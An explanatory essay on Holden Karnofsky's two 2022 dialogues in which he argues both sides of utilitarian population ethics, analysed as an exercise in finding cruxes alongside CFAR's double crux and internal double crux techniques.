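# Holden Karnofsky's written debates with himself as a way of finding cruxes

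## Karnofsky's dialogues and the idea of a crux

In early 2022 Holden Karnofsky published two dialogues in which he argues with himself about ethics. One speaker is a utilitarian, who thinks, roughly, that the right choice is the one that does the greatest good for the greatest number. The other speaker doubts utilitarianism.

Karnofsky co-founded and ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In January 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic to work on its safety policy (Fortune, 2025). He started his personal blog, Cold Takes, in July 2021 and named it for his habit of posting pieces a month or more after writing them.

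The dialogues also bear on the broader question of whether a person can find out what a disagreement depends on by writing both sides of it. Rationalists, a loose community around the web forum LessWrong that tries to improve how people reason, use the word "crux" for a belief that a disagreement depends on. Karnofsky doesn't use the word in either dialogue, so reading them as a search for cruxes is an interpretation.

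### The future-proof ethics series

Both dialogues belong to a series on what Karnofsky calls future-proof ethics, which means making ethical decisions that one could still be proud of after a great deal of moral progress. Common sense once approved of slavery and of hanging people for homosexuality, so someone who simply follows the common sense of 2022 risks making similar mistakes. Karnofsky instead suggests a system built from a few principles that have survived a lot of scrutiny. The most important one for the dialogues is thin utilitarianism, which gives every benefit and harm a consistent weight, so that enough small benefits outweigh any harm. It applies only to some decisions, such as where to donate.

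Karnofsky had two about equally important aims for the series. He wanted to explain to outsiders why effective altruists, people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, hold views that look strange, such as that future generations or even insects deserve high priority. He also wanted to show effective altruists the limits of this way of thinking, because he suspected that some of them thought it was more future-proof than it is. Before the series began, he had promised in Cold Takes' *First Post* (2021) to present the best case he knew for a "hardcore utilitarian" ethics, along with its weaknesses.

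The first dialogue, *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, came out on 15 February 2022. In it, Karnofsky has his utilitarian argue that enough pleasant days at the beach can outweigh a death, and that a donor with $1 billion might rightly spend all of it on one kind of charity. The second followed on 29 March and is about whether letting extra people live is as good as preventing deaths. In both introductions, Karnofsky promises that the non-utilitarian will raise "more sophisticated objections" in future dialogues. Those dialogues never appeared on his blog, Cold Takes, where the list of posts goes from the second dialogue to pieces on governance, nonprofit boards and AI. The list also lacks the essays he had planned on the weaknesses of future-proof ethics and on how to compromise between it and common sense. Most of the planned criticism is therefore missing, which matters for anyone who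 wants to treat the two dialogues as a balanced debate.

### How the dialogues work

Karnofsky calls the speakers Utilitarian Holden (UH) and Non-Utilitarian Holden (NUH). UH opens and closes each dialogue. He proposes a principle or a choice between imaginary worlds, asks whether NUH accepts it, and builds on the answer. NUH objects, concedes provisionally, or says that something must have gone wrong somewhere.

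Karnofsky says the pieces represent "actual dialogues I've had with myself", and infers that neither side is a pure straw man. But he warns in the same sentence that each dialogue mainly illustrates UH's views and how UH would answer basic objections. If he did have these dialogues, NUH's doubts are ones he has really felt, but he chose which of them to print and kept the harder ones for later.

In the second dialogue, *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, Karnofsky asks readers not to dismiss a thought experiment's choice between A and B by saying that such choices never come up in real life. If one step of the argument fails to convince them, he suggests that they pretend to accept it and see whether the rest would persuade them. His reason is that philosophy tries to separate what a person values from what that person believes about the world.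 Readers can also use this advice to test whether the doubtful step is why they disagree. If granting it persuades them, it is; otherwise, they have some other objection.

At the end of the second dialogue, Karnofsky speaks as himself and expresses a lot of sympathy for both closing positions. He finds UH "compelling, but not wholly convincing". If he had $1 billion to spend, the arguments so far would persuade him to put a chunk of it, though probably not the majority, into reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Thinking about these arguments has made him warmer towards some of UH's odd conclusions, but also less sure that it is so important to have a future-proof ethics at all, which was the purpose of the exercise.

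### What a crux is

A belief is a crux for a conclusion if changing your mind about the belief would also change your mind about the conclusion. *Crux*, an entry in LessWrong's glossary by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, gives a short definition that requires only that your mind would change "a lot". Its example is the belief that it is raining. One crux for that belief is that you are outdoors and can see and feel the water coming down. Another is that you are not dreaming, which hardly anyone would offer as an argument for rain, so a crux can be an assumption that nobody has thought to state.

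A crux differs from the topic of a dispute, though the two are easy to confuse. "Should schools have dress codes?" is a topic. In *Double Crux*, a chapter from the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, Sabien imagines someone who favours dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften class divisions. If good evidence showed that dress codes do neither, this person might change their mind, or might discover another reason they hadn't stated. Either way, the conversation has moved from a general position to a question a researcher could investigate.

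A crux is also not necessarily the strongest argument. Suppose a donor supports a clinic because careful studies show that it saves lives cheaply, and also because her sister runs it. The studies are her best argument, but they are not her crux, because she would keep giving if they turned out to be wrong. The weakest argument is an even poorer guide, since an opponent can refute it without changing the conclusion. Sabien points out that people who are trying to win have a motive to hide their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the other side wastes its time on the rest.

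Suppose someone is 80% confident that a plan will work if belief B is true, but only 20% confident if B is false. B is then a crux for the plan. If another belief, D, proved false, the same person's confidence would fall only from 80% to 78%. D is not a crux, even if it is interesting or everyone argues about it.

How sure the person already is of B also matters. At a 50% chance that B is true, overall confidence in the plan is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, and finding out whether B is true will shift it by 30 percentage points up or down. At a 99% chance, overall confidence is 79.4% and the expected shift is only about 1.2 points, because the answer will almost certainly be the one the person expects. This is why nobody checks "I am not dreaming," even though it is a crux for rain. A crux is worth investigating if it would change the conclusion and is in real doubt.

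The Forecasting Research Institute used a measure of this sort in 2023, when it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. They looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would shift their forecasts most in expectation. Answering one of the best questions they found would, in expectation, close only about 5% of the gap between the two camps. In this dispute, commonly discussed topics such as the near-term economic effects of AI did not look like strong cruxes.

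A view need not have a single crux. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes a case where someone would change their mind if they gave up both B and C, but not if they gave up only one. They can honestly answer "no" when an opponent asks about each point separately, even though their view depends on holding at least one of them.

### Double crux

A double crux is a crux shared by two people who disagree about it. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017), an earlier essay that CFAR also published on its site, starts from a disagreement over a statement A, for example that middle school students should wear uniforms. The two people then look for a second statement B that meets three conditions: they also disagree about B, the person who believes A would give it up if B turned out false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out true. In the uniforms case, B might be that uniforms make it harder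 for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes.

The same name also refers to the conversation technique for finding such a statement. The partners first pin down what they mean, preferably with a specific test case. Then each lists their own cruxes, and they compare lists. When they have a candidate, they spend time "inhabiting" both sides of it to check that it is central to the disagreement and that settling it would shift their views. Often it isn't, so they look for a C or a D beneath it.

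Sabien counts finding B as a success even before anyone has settled whether it is true, because both people now accept that if B then A, and if not B then not A. They still disagree, but they agree about what evidence would matter. The essay also explains that cooperation should save effort, because each person knows the structure of their own beliefs far better than an opponent can guess it and can point out the beliefs their position depends on. In the handbook chapter, Sabien says that the technique rests on informal theories and had "yet to receive formal study".

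Someone arguing with themselves seems to have an advantage here, since they hold both sets of beliefs. (CFAR's internal double crux exercise builds on this idea by having two conflicting parts of one person take turns speaking.) But UH and NUH fit Sabien's scheme awkwardly. He prefers a B that is concrete and checkable, and the two Holdens already have all the same facts. They disagree about which principles to accept and how much to trust an intuition that conflicts with a principle, and no experiment will settle that.

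### Learning by writing

A week after the first dialogue, on 22 February 2022, Karnofsky described how he forms opinions in general. He does not mention the dialogues there, but the habit he describes is very close to what they put on the page. Karnofsky, in *Learning By Writing*, says that he organises his learning around writing rather than reading, in eight steps:

1. Pick a topic.
2. Read a little about it, or talk to people.
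3. Write down and defend a hypothesis, however premature.
4. List the weaknesses in that case.
5. Choose a sub-question and read more.
6. Revise the claim, or switch sides.
7. Go through steps 3 to 6 again, many times.
8. Show a draft to other people and use their criticism to keep going.

Karnofsky's running example is the claim that human life has gradually and consistently improved throughout history. He read the relevant parts of two well-known books that defend it, *Better Angels of our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, and looked for their critics. He then wrote down a bold version of the claim: life has improved throughout history, the best data cover the last few hundred years, and there is no evidence that the murky earliest times were an exception; in fact, hunter-gatherers were very violent. He tries to state such a view strongly and rebut every counterargument, which he says "generally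 fails almost immediately".

Step 4 is meant to address this failure. Karnofsky plays devil's advocate against himself, arguing the other side whether or not he believes it. He looks for people who contradict him and takes their best points. He also searches his own text for claims where he hasn't looked properly at both sides and might change his mind if he did. This search comes close to the definition of a crux worth investigating, because it picks out points that are uncertain and could change his mind. In the example, he found three worries. All his charts came from books that might be biased. He had only skimmed the critics of the claim about violence. And even if hunter-gatherers were violent, the rest of their lives might have been good, as Wikipedia seemed to suggest.

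Once he had written the claim down, he could see which of these to pursue. He had written that a huge number of charts show improvement over the last few centuries, so a close study of any one chart would be a poor use of time. If one chart turned out to be wrong, the others would still support the claim; in the terms of the invented example, he would go from 80% to 78%. The weak points were the older periods, which the charts did not cover, and the chance that some quite different collection of charts showed the opposite. He notes that someone who tried to understand every sub-debate before writing anything could read forever, because "has life got better?" breaks up into a separate question for each measure of well-being and each period.

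Step 6 is closest to the dialogues. Karnofsky often reverses his hypothesis even when nothing has convinced him that it is wrong, because arguing for the other side can be productive when he feels uneasy about his own. He says he gets further by noticing how he feels about the best arguments for each side than by trying to be even-handed from the start. So he reversed his first claim. The new version was that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, that agriculture destroyed this, and that humanity has been recovering ever since. He then looked for the best evidence that life was better before farming.

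He writes of the two drafts, "I now think both are wrong." His search had led him to gender relations and violence as the most confusing parts of the question, and he changed his main conclusion on each several times. He concluded that gender relations before agriculture were probably bad, contrary to Wikipedia's rosy account, though the evidence is not conclusive. He also concluded that hunter-gatherers had high rates of violence, as *Better Angels* claims, but that violence probably got worse after agriculture arrived and fell only later. Neither conclusion appears in either draft. The flip was useful because it led him to read things that a defender of the first draft had no reason to look up.

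Karnofsky does not claim to be especially good at finding cruxes. He writes that if he were better at "noticing which points are really crucial" he could probably do something twice as good in half the time, and that after a very long investigation he often realises most of the work was unnecessary. When he can no longer easily find flaws in his own case, he shares it with acquaintances, and then with experts and the public, who do much of the remaining work of finding weaknesses.

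## The dialogue on extra lives, argument by argument

The second dialogue is about whether extra lives are as good as prevented deaths. This matters to donors because extinction would rule out an enormous number of future lives. An argument is a crux if NUH would spend $1 billion differently after conceding it. Karnofsky doesn't apply this test himself, so the answers below for each argument are an interpretation of the dialogue.

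### UH's arithmetic

Karnofsky has UH suppose that if humanity avoids extinction, about 10¹⁸ people (a billion billion) will ever live. UH gives that future a 1% chance, which leaves 10¹⁶ people in expectation. He then imagines someone with two ways to help. One would prevent at most 10,000 early deaths today, which is already very ambitious. The other would cut the risk of extinction by 1% of 1% of 1% of 1%, or one in 100 million:

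10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

The second option helps 100 million people in expectation, 10,000 times as many as the first. UH imagines everyone who could ever exist gathered in one place. More than 99.999% of them are not yet born, and they can't see why anyone would hesitate to choose the second option.

In the first dialogue, Karnofsky assumes that every $2,000 spent on bednets prevents one child's death from malaria, so $1 billion would prevent 500,000 deaths. UH never says how far the same money would reduce extinction risk. Suppose it bought only the one-in-100-million reduction. If possible people count fully, that reduction is worth 100 million lives in expectation, far more than the bednets would save. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves about 80 lives in expectation, far fewer than the bednets.

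On these numbers, the two options break even when an extra life is worth 1/200 of a prevented death. It is therefore a crux whether possible people count at all, but not whether they count equally. NUH could answer "no" to the question in the dialogue's title and still lose the argument about how to spend the money.

NUH first worries that UH's view would oblige people to have as many children as they can. UH replies that he is talking about donations and careers, that reproductive autonomy is important and has an ugly history of being violated, and that having a child has no clear effect on how many people will ever live. This reply limits where the principle applies, and NUH can accept it without changing where he would donate. NUH then states his real position, which is that possible people don't count because making someone more likely to exist doesn't benefit that person.

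### Better lives and more lives

UH's first challenge starts from climate change. If the worst effects are 80 years away, most of the victims are not yet alive, and NUH agrees that their interests matter. But a world that limits climate change will contain different people from a world that doesn't, because any large policy changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. So there is no fixed group of future people whom the policy makes better off.

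NUH gives up the idea that only particular, actual people matter. He keeps a narrower view called neutrality, which holds that it is good if better-off people exist instead of worse-off people, but that adding people with reasonably good lives makes the world neither better nor worse. UH tests this view with three worlds, scoring each life out of 10.

| World | Lives | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
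| A | 5 billion at 8 | 40 billion | 8 |
| B | 5 billion at 8.1 and 5 billion at 7 | 75.5 billion | 7.55 |
| C | 10 billion at 8 | 80 billion | 8 |

UH compares the worlds in pairs, because appealing to the totals would assume what he is trying to prove. B seems better than A, because 5 billion people have slightly better lives and the additional 5 billion are, according to NUH, neutral. C seems better than B, because half the population loses 0.1 and the other half gains a full point. If "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, C is better than A. But C is A with twice as many people, so neutrality must be wrong.

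NUH shares both intuitions and doesn't know what to think about C and A. He suggests that adding people might be bad. UH answers that extinction would then be wonderful, and NUH drops the idea.

He could have resisted the argument in other ways. Someone who ranks worlds by average well-being would deny that B is better than A. Greaves describes a drawback of this view in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field that UH recommends. On this view, it can be better to add a few people with miserable lives than many people whose lives are good but below average, because the larger group can lower the average more.

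Greaves also gives a quicker argument against neutrality, which she credits to the philosopher John Broome. If adding a person leaves a world exactly as good as before, then adding someone at wellbeing level 5 is as good as adding the same person at level 100, which is absurd. A defender of neutrality can reply that worlds with different populations can't be compared. But then a future of bliss is no better than a future of hell whenever the two contain different people.

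If NUH conceded that C beats A, he would be conceding only that extra good lives have some value. Each one could still be worth less than 1/200 as much as a prevented death, so this argument alone doesn't change how to spend the $1 billion.

### Good lives and bad lives

In the second challenge, UH asks whether it would be valuable to prevent a horrible dystopia in a distant corner of the galaxy, where most people would wish they didn't exist, and leave nothing there instead. NUH says it would be enormously valuable. He now holds the asymmetric view that preventing bad lives is good but preventing good lives is neutral.

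Every new life has some chance of being terrible, so if bad lives count against creating people and good lives count for nothing, the best number of future people is zero. UH makes the same point about whole civilisations. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a 99% chance of an enormous flourishing civilisation and a 1% chance of an equally enormous dystopia. NUH's view implies that extinction would be better than survival, a conclusion NUH also rejects.

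UH concludes that NUH must think the flourishing civilisation at least 1% as good as the dystopia is bad. The arithmetic holds up. Call the value of flourishing g and the badness of dystopia b, and set extinction at zero. The gamble is worth taking if

0.99g − 0.01b ≥ 0, so g ≥ b/99, or about 1.01% of b.

The 1% comes entirely from the odds UH chose. With a 10% chance of dystopia, flourishing would have to be at least 11% as good as dystopia is bad.

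The inference also depends on why NUH wants humanity to survive. If harms add up, not wanting everyone alive today to die can't be enough of a reason, since a 1% chance of 10¹⁸ horrible lives is 10¹⁶ such lives in expectation, more than a million times the present population. A better answer for him is that he values the survival of humanity as a whole, and this value doesn't grow with the number of people. UH moves quickly from "a flourishing civilization" to "10^18 flourishing lives", and NUH could accept the first and reject the second.

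If he accepts both, that changes where the money should go. Suppose that preventing one horrible life is worth at least as much as preventing one early death. An extra flourishing life is then worth at least 1/99 of a prevented death, which is above the break-even point of 1/200. This challenge comes closer to a crux than UH's other one.

### The very repugnant conclusion

NUH admits that he is confused, but says that confusing him is different from convincing him. He points out that UH's view has ugly results as well. World D has 10¹⁸ flourishing people. World E has 10¹⁸ people in horrible suffering, plus a larger number, N, whose lives are worth living but mediocre. If extra lives have value that adds up, some N makes E better than D. With invented scores of +8 for a flourishing life, −8 for a horrible one and +1 for a mediocre one, E wins once N passes 1.6 × 10¹⁹. Philosophers call this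 the very repugnant conclusion. (The ordinary repugnant conclusion leaves out the suffering: a big enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than any flourishing world.)

*Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet* (2022), a reader's blog post published the day after the dialogue, denies that any N would be large enough. It argues that only individuals suffer, so nobody experiences a sum of happiness across people.

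UH concedes that no theory feels right in every case. NUH replies that somebody may yet find one that does. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such a theory "Theory X", and UH says that impossibility theorems strongly suggest it doesn't exist. In one such theorem, Arrhenius (2000) proved that no theory of population can meet all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable.

Since everyone has to accept something strange, UH picks the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. He likes its simplicity, and he suspects that people recoil from World E because they can't grasp how large N would have to be. He also asks NUH to imagine that someone made a costly effort 1,000 years ago to save the lives of NUH's ancestors, and suggests that NUH's own existence would be part of the good that person did.

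The theorems support UH a little more than he says. According to Greaves, every existing one includes a condition that rules out the repugnant conclusion or a close relative, so anyone who accepts those conclusions avoids all the theorems. But a theorem shows only that its conditions conflict, and people can disagree about which to drop. The philosopher Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making happy people happier can make up for someone else's misery. He thinks a good theory should forbid that trade, so those theorems don't trouble him. NUH could have made the same objection, since he has just recoiled from World E.

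The very repugnant conclusion is probably not a crux for how to spend the $1 billion. Nobody who funds work to prevent extinction is choosing between D and E, and a person could prefer D for any N and still think a flourishing future is very valuable. Accepting the total view would change how the money is spent, but so would accepting many weaker views.

### "Up to some point" and the beach

NUH then offers a compromise. Extra happy lives have some value, but perhaps they matter less beyond some point, or perhaps no number of them can matter more than helping people who already exist.

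If the limit were low enough, his money would still go to bednets. On the figures above, the limit would have to make the whole future worth less than preventing 5 × 10¹⁵ deaths.

Philosophers have worked out versions of the first idea, which Greaves calls variable value theories. In one, a world's value is its average well-being multiplied by a function of population size that levels off. This implies that no number of barely worthwhile lives can be better than a large flourishing world, but for big populations the theory behaves like the average view and has the same problems. Another version avoids those problems but ranks some equal distributions below unequal ones. If Jim's well-being is 100 and Bob's is 20, moving 40 points from Jim to Bob, leaving both at 60, makes the world worse under this version.

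UH instead says that the compromise contradicts what he established in the first dialogue, where he argued that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. In that argument, NUH may press one of four buttons.

| Button | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Person 1 gets a nice day at the beach |
| 1A | With a probability of 1 in 100 million, a beach day for every one of 100 million people |
| 2 | Person 2 gets a few hours at the beach |
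| 3 | Person 2 escapes a 1-in-100-million chance of dying in their prime |

The argument has four steps:

1. Button 1 beats Button 2, because a larger benefit for one person is better than a smaller benefit for another.
2. Button 2 beats Button 3. Driving about two and a half miles carries roughly this risk of death, and people happily drive further than that to a beach. Person 2 would therefore prefer Button 2, and UH's "win-win" principle tells NUH to choose whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody.
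3. Button 1A is as good as Button 1. If none of the 100 million people knows which of them is Person 1, both buttons give each of them the same 1-in-100-million chance of a beach day.
4. Button 1A therefore beats Button 3. Remove the 1-in-100-million chance from both, and 100 million beach days outweigh one death.

NUH resists most at step 2, where he wonders whether Person 2 is being irrational. UH answers that anyone who took such risks seriously would never leave the house. He makes the same argument about the risk of being tortured to death, since people do little to reduce their small risk of being kidnapped. NUH says UH sounds like the villain of a superhero film. UH replies that in practice he opposes "ends justify the means" thinking, and that rules such as "don't lie" remain useful because nobody can foresee all of an action's consequences.

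UH's argument has a gap when UH extends it to extra lives. Persons 1 and 2 exist whichever button NUH presses, so it makes sense to ask what is better for them. But NUH said at the start that coming into existence doesn't benefit anyone, so he can hold that extra lives make the world somewhat better without being better for anybody. In that case, the win-win principle doesn't apply to extra lives.

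A reader of the series raised another objection, which would block the argument even for people who already exist. It relies on limited aggregation, the view that numbers matter when harms are of roughly comparable size, but that no number of trivial harms outweighs a grave one. *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* (Steuwer 2021) gives the example of Anne, a miner trapped in a shaft. Many people think that rescuers should save her however many sore throats they could cure with the same money. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) explains that on this view enough lost limbs could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could.

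Which step a limited aggregator should reject depends on how they treat risk. One version of limited aggregation compares each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. It conflicts with step 3 because Person 1 stands to lose a whole beach day, while each of the 100 million stands to lose only a tiny chance of one, which is too little to count against Person 1's loss. Francis thinks this version favours identifiable people far too much. In his example, a lottery will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and a rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who otherwise faces certain death. Under this version, the rescuer should save Ted, because each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of dying.

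A second version compares people's claims within each possible outcome. If the chances in Buttons 1A and 3 are independent, the death and the beach days will almost never compete in the same outcome, so a limited aggregator can accept that 1A beats 3. They can still reject UH's last move, because removing the chances sets a certain death against 100 million beach days. Steuwer argues that this version is still far from well defined.

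Philosophers still disagree about limited aggregation. *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) argues from cases involving risk that no view of this kind can be adequate. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) replies that the same conflict arises without risk, and blames the principles about sequences of choices that Horton's argument relies on. NUH never tries limited aggregation, although it is probably his best defence.

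UH needs NUH to accept that an extra life is worth something and that this value keeps adding up as the number of lives grows. If NUH accepts both claims, the $1 billion goes to reducing extinction risk. Otherwise, it can stay in bednets.

### Whether giving needs a system

NUH does neither. He says he would think UH was "making a perfectly good case" in a philosophy seminar, but he feels talked into seeing no alternative. He didn't start donating to make more future people possible, and he doesn't need a consistent theory of population to give money away. He can prevent early deaths and improve education, which almost everyone agrees is good, and use math to do as much of each as possible.

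The first dialogue makes a similar point with a different argument. UH compares bednets with a programme that gives one disadvantaged American student a much better school education for every $15,000. UH reasons that most people would rather avoid an early death than get better schooling, and that bednets are cheaper, so UH would spend the whole $1 billion on bednets as long as the cost of preventing a death stays at $2,000.

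NUH objects that he wouldn't put all his savings into one stock or spend all his money on bananas. UH answers that the hundredth banana of the week is worth less than the first, whereas the bednets in his example go on saving lives at the same price. NUH also fears that the whole sum might achieve nothing. UH replies that this shouldn't worry the people NUH wants to help, because to any one of them, guaranteed help for half the group is as good as a 50% chance of help for everyone. Finally, NUH says he has benefited from an unfair society and feels he owes something to those who haven't. He admits that this is about what he himself owes rather than what other people would prefer.

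UH ends both dialogues with the same complaint. He wants to give as people would want him to if they were choosing without knowing who they would turn out to be. For that he needs a view about who counts as "others", and he thinks possible people probably do. He accepts that he may be wrong and do no good at all, but says the same is true of NUH.

By this stage NUH has stopped contesting the arguments about population, but he still wouldn't spend the money differently. The nearest the dialogue comes to a double crux is whether their giving has to follow one consistent system, which is a separate question from how many people there should be. NUH would have little basis for resisting UH if he agreed that it does. Without that requirement, UH could pay for some schools while still thinking the total view is the best theory available.

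It is also ambiguous. A person who feels tricked by a long argument may be rejecting the demand for consistency. Or they may suspect that one of the premises is false without knowing which, in which case they could still want a consistent system. Karnofsky doesn't have UH ask which of these NUH means.

Karnofsky himself takes a position between the two. Based on these arguments, he would give a chunk of the money to reducing existential risk, but probably not the majority. He thinks something like UH's view is his best chance of an ethics centred on other people, but he expects to argue later that this ideal is probably unattainable.

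He adds that he finds a different case for working on risks from AI more compelling, which is that these risks are so large and so neglected that they would deserve attention even on much lower estimates of how many people they might affect. NUH could accept this case without changing his mind about population. At $2,000 per death averted, spending $1 billion on his bednets would save 500,000 people. If the same money reduced the chance of everyone alive today being killed by AI, and the reduction was more than one in 16,000, it would save more people on average, even without counting possible people.

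## Whether one person can argue both sides fairly

Non-Utilitarian Holden (NUH) can raise only the objections that Karnofsky thought of and chose to print. Readers who replied online raised others, and some of these readers rejected assumptions that both speakers share.

### What readers added

One reader leaned towards Kant's ethics, which judges actions by the duties people owe each other rather than by total well-being. This reader thought the crux was what makes anything valuable, and drew on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that things are good or bad only for someone. If Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than she does, giving it to him is better for Jack and worse for Jill, but neither better nor worse overall. On this view, benefits to different people don't add up to a total, and nobody loses out by never existing.

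NUH makes the second point early in the dialogue but never the first. Instead he agrees to rank Worlds A, B and C, which soon traps him. The Kantian reader would have refused to rank them, but suspected that NUH was a consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their results. The reader thought NUH was conceding too much if he wasn't one.

Karnofsky asked why the present generation shouldn't do whatever suits it best, if acting on climate change is merely better for some people and worse for others. He also asked whom the action benefits, if a completely different set of people will exist without it. The reader answered that people have duties to whoever comes to exist, so ignoring climate change would wrong those who then have to live with it. The reader admitted to dodging the question about the three worlds, because an ethics of duties gives little guidance on a bare choice between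 outcomes. Karnofsky also asked whether it is wrong to have a child who might suffer terribly. The reader tentatively suggested multiplying each wrong by its probability, which brings back some of the arithmetic that the view was meant to avoid.

Karnofsky explained that NUH isn't fully committed to consequentialism but has many consequentialist intuitions he would like to keep. That is why NUH goes along with so many of UH's questions. It also shows a limit of self-debate, since neither side argues for a view that doesn't tempt the author. The Kantian view is a crux by the $1 billion test, because someone who accepts it can't add up 10¹⁶ possible lives and weigh the total against bednets. They would also find it harder to explain why saving 500,000 children is better than saving five.

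Another reader thought that self-described utilitarians had narrowed the options too early. Parents are free to have children or not, but they owe a lot to the children they do have, and the reader suggested that population ethics could work the same way. To address how many people there should be, the reader compared the future to an unused garden. People have different ideas about what to plant there, and a utilitarian gets a vote like everyone else. This comparison would have given NUH a reason for his claim that he doesn't need to pick a theory of population.

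A third reader accepted Karnofsky's advice to set practical complications aside during a thought experiment, but wanted people to bring them back after answering the isolated question and decide how much weight the answer deserves. If research proved that green objects calm people slightly and red ones distress them, green objects would be better, other things being equal, but anyone can tell that the effect is too small for a charity to start painting everything green. Nobody has a similar way to judge how much Worlds A, B and C should count relative to a donor's other reasons for giving. Without this final weighing, a dialogue on a single question favours UH, whose whole case fits within that question.

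### The objections Karnofsky held back

Karnofsky gave some of NUH's promised stronger objections in a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. He said that he had begun another dialogue, aimed at "hardcore" utilitarians, and might publish it someday or never. He had also set out his reservations about utilitarianism in a private document from 2017 or 2018, at least three years before he wrote NUH's lines, so he could have made NUH a stronger opponent.

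His first objection, about the burden of proof, is that even the most systematic ethical theory relies on an inner voice that says what is right, because that voice judges all the thought experiments. A utilitarian therefore can't tell him to ignore it when it objects to moving all of Open Philanthropy's money out of farm animal welfare. NUH has the same reluctance in the dialogue but doesn't give this argument for it.

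Karnofsky then says that utilitarians seem consistent partly because nobody designs thought experiments to trouble them. He offers one in which an asteroid is about to destroy Cleveland, stopping it would cost 35 cents, and the city's destruction would have no effect on the long-run future. A utilitarian who thinks that money always does more good by reducing extinction risk would have to let the city be destroyed. Karnofsky expects that most of them would save it.

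Whether this troubles UH depends on how many future people he counts. If, as before, $1 billion buys 100 million lives in expectation, then 35 cents buys 0.035 of a life, and UH should save Cleveland without hesitation. But Karnofsky also mentions estimates of 10⁵⁰ future people. If the same money reduced extinction risk by the same amount, 35 cents would buy about 3.5 × 10³² lives, and UH would have to choose not to save Cleveland.

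He also asks how utilitarians know that honesty produces the best results, when many of them are far more honest than most successful and powerful people. NUH could have asked this in the first dialogue, when UH defended rules such as "don't lie", but he didn't.

Karnofsky's most ambitious objection is to impartiality. At a minimum, he says, being impartial means caring equally about two people who are physically identical, wherever they are. But if there is any chance that the universe is infinite, a dollar given to charity might help infinitely many people and harm infinitely many others. Depending on the order in which you count these people, the dollar helps one person for every 1,000 it harms, or 1,000 for every one it harms. An impartial person has no reason to prefer either order and so can't say whether the dollar does any good.

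One way to handle infinitely many people is to count them for less the further they are from a chosen centre. If each person counts half as much as the one before, the total is only twice the first person's weight. Karnofsky prefers a system called UDASSA, which gives people less weight the longer the computer program needed to pick them out. He admits this is arbitrary, since the choice of programming language would affect who matters, but he thinks it is the best candidate for a simple utilitarian system.

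Giving up strict impartiality needn't change where the $1 billion goes. Suppose each person counts for less than the one before by only one part in 10²⁰. Infinitely many people then add up to a finite total of 10²⁰ full lives. Yet the 10¹⁸th person still counts about 99% as much as the first, and UH needs an extra life to be worth only 1/200 of a prevented death. A much steeper discount would move the money back to bednets, but it isn't needed to keep the total finite.

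Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that nobody has fully explained why induction works either, yet people sensibly go on expecting the future to resemble the past. He suggested that perhaps they should also keep impartial ethics and hope that someone repairs it. Karnofsky answered that induction has no good rival, but impartial ethics does, because a person can try to be good without having a system. His answer adds an argument for the position NUH takes at the end of the second dialogue. It also supports the reading that the crux is whether ethics needs a system.

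In the interview, Karnofsky said that less than half of a large pot of money should be spent according to the utilitarian worldview. In 2022 he would have given extinction risk a chunk of it, but probably not the majority. The two answers are close, as one would expect if he already had these objections in mind when he wrote the dialogues.

### Internal double crux

CFAR designed a more even-handed kind of self-debate. Internal double crux is for someone who is at odds with themselves, such as a person who wants to get good at running but would rather stay on the couch and watch Netflix. The exercise assumes that each side has noticed something true. Running is good for long-term health, while the couch may be the right place after an exhausting week. It works like this:

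1. Find the disagreement and give each side a name that it would accept. "Laze around" is unfair to the side that wants to rest.
2. Speak as one side, and write down one important thing that the other side is missing.
3. Switch sides. Acknowledge some truth in what the first side wrote, then add one point in reply.
4. Keep alternating until the disagreement dissolves or turns into a deeper one, which may need new names.

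The person arguing both sides also acts as moderator and gives extra help to whichever side they like less. The aim is for both sides to change their minds.

Karnofsky's dialogues don't follow these rules. NUH concedes something at almost every stage, while UH's main concession is that no theory of population feels right in every case. When NUH complains of having been "tricked/talked into seeing no alternative", UH answers that the detailed argument has obscured some simple principles, and restates them. A moderator would have asked UH to find some truth in the complaint before answering it. Still, Karnofsky let NUH make the complaint and didn't have him give in afterwards.

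Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR, later came to suspect that internal double crux often caused the problem NUH complains of. She guessed that people used it to let the more verbal part of their mind confuse or overpower the less verbal part, even when the verbal part was wrong. She described a man she called Bob, who had burned out doing AI safety work. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He returned to the work and burned out badly about a year later. Salamon had several similar stories, and concluded that people often used the exercise to talk themselves into things they had some other motive for believing.

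Others had better experiences. One user said the exercise had taught them to listen to their non-verbal parts, and doubted that it usually did the opposite. They had spent little time looking for cruxes because the answer was usually obvious once both sides had spoken. The instructor who wrote CFAR's description of the exercise had taught it to well over 100 people. More than a dozen had found it very helpful, and the instructor had heard no negative reports. But Bob was also happy after his session, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence unless someone asks people again a year later.

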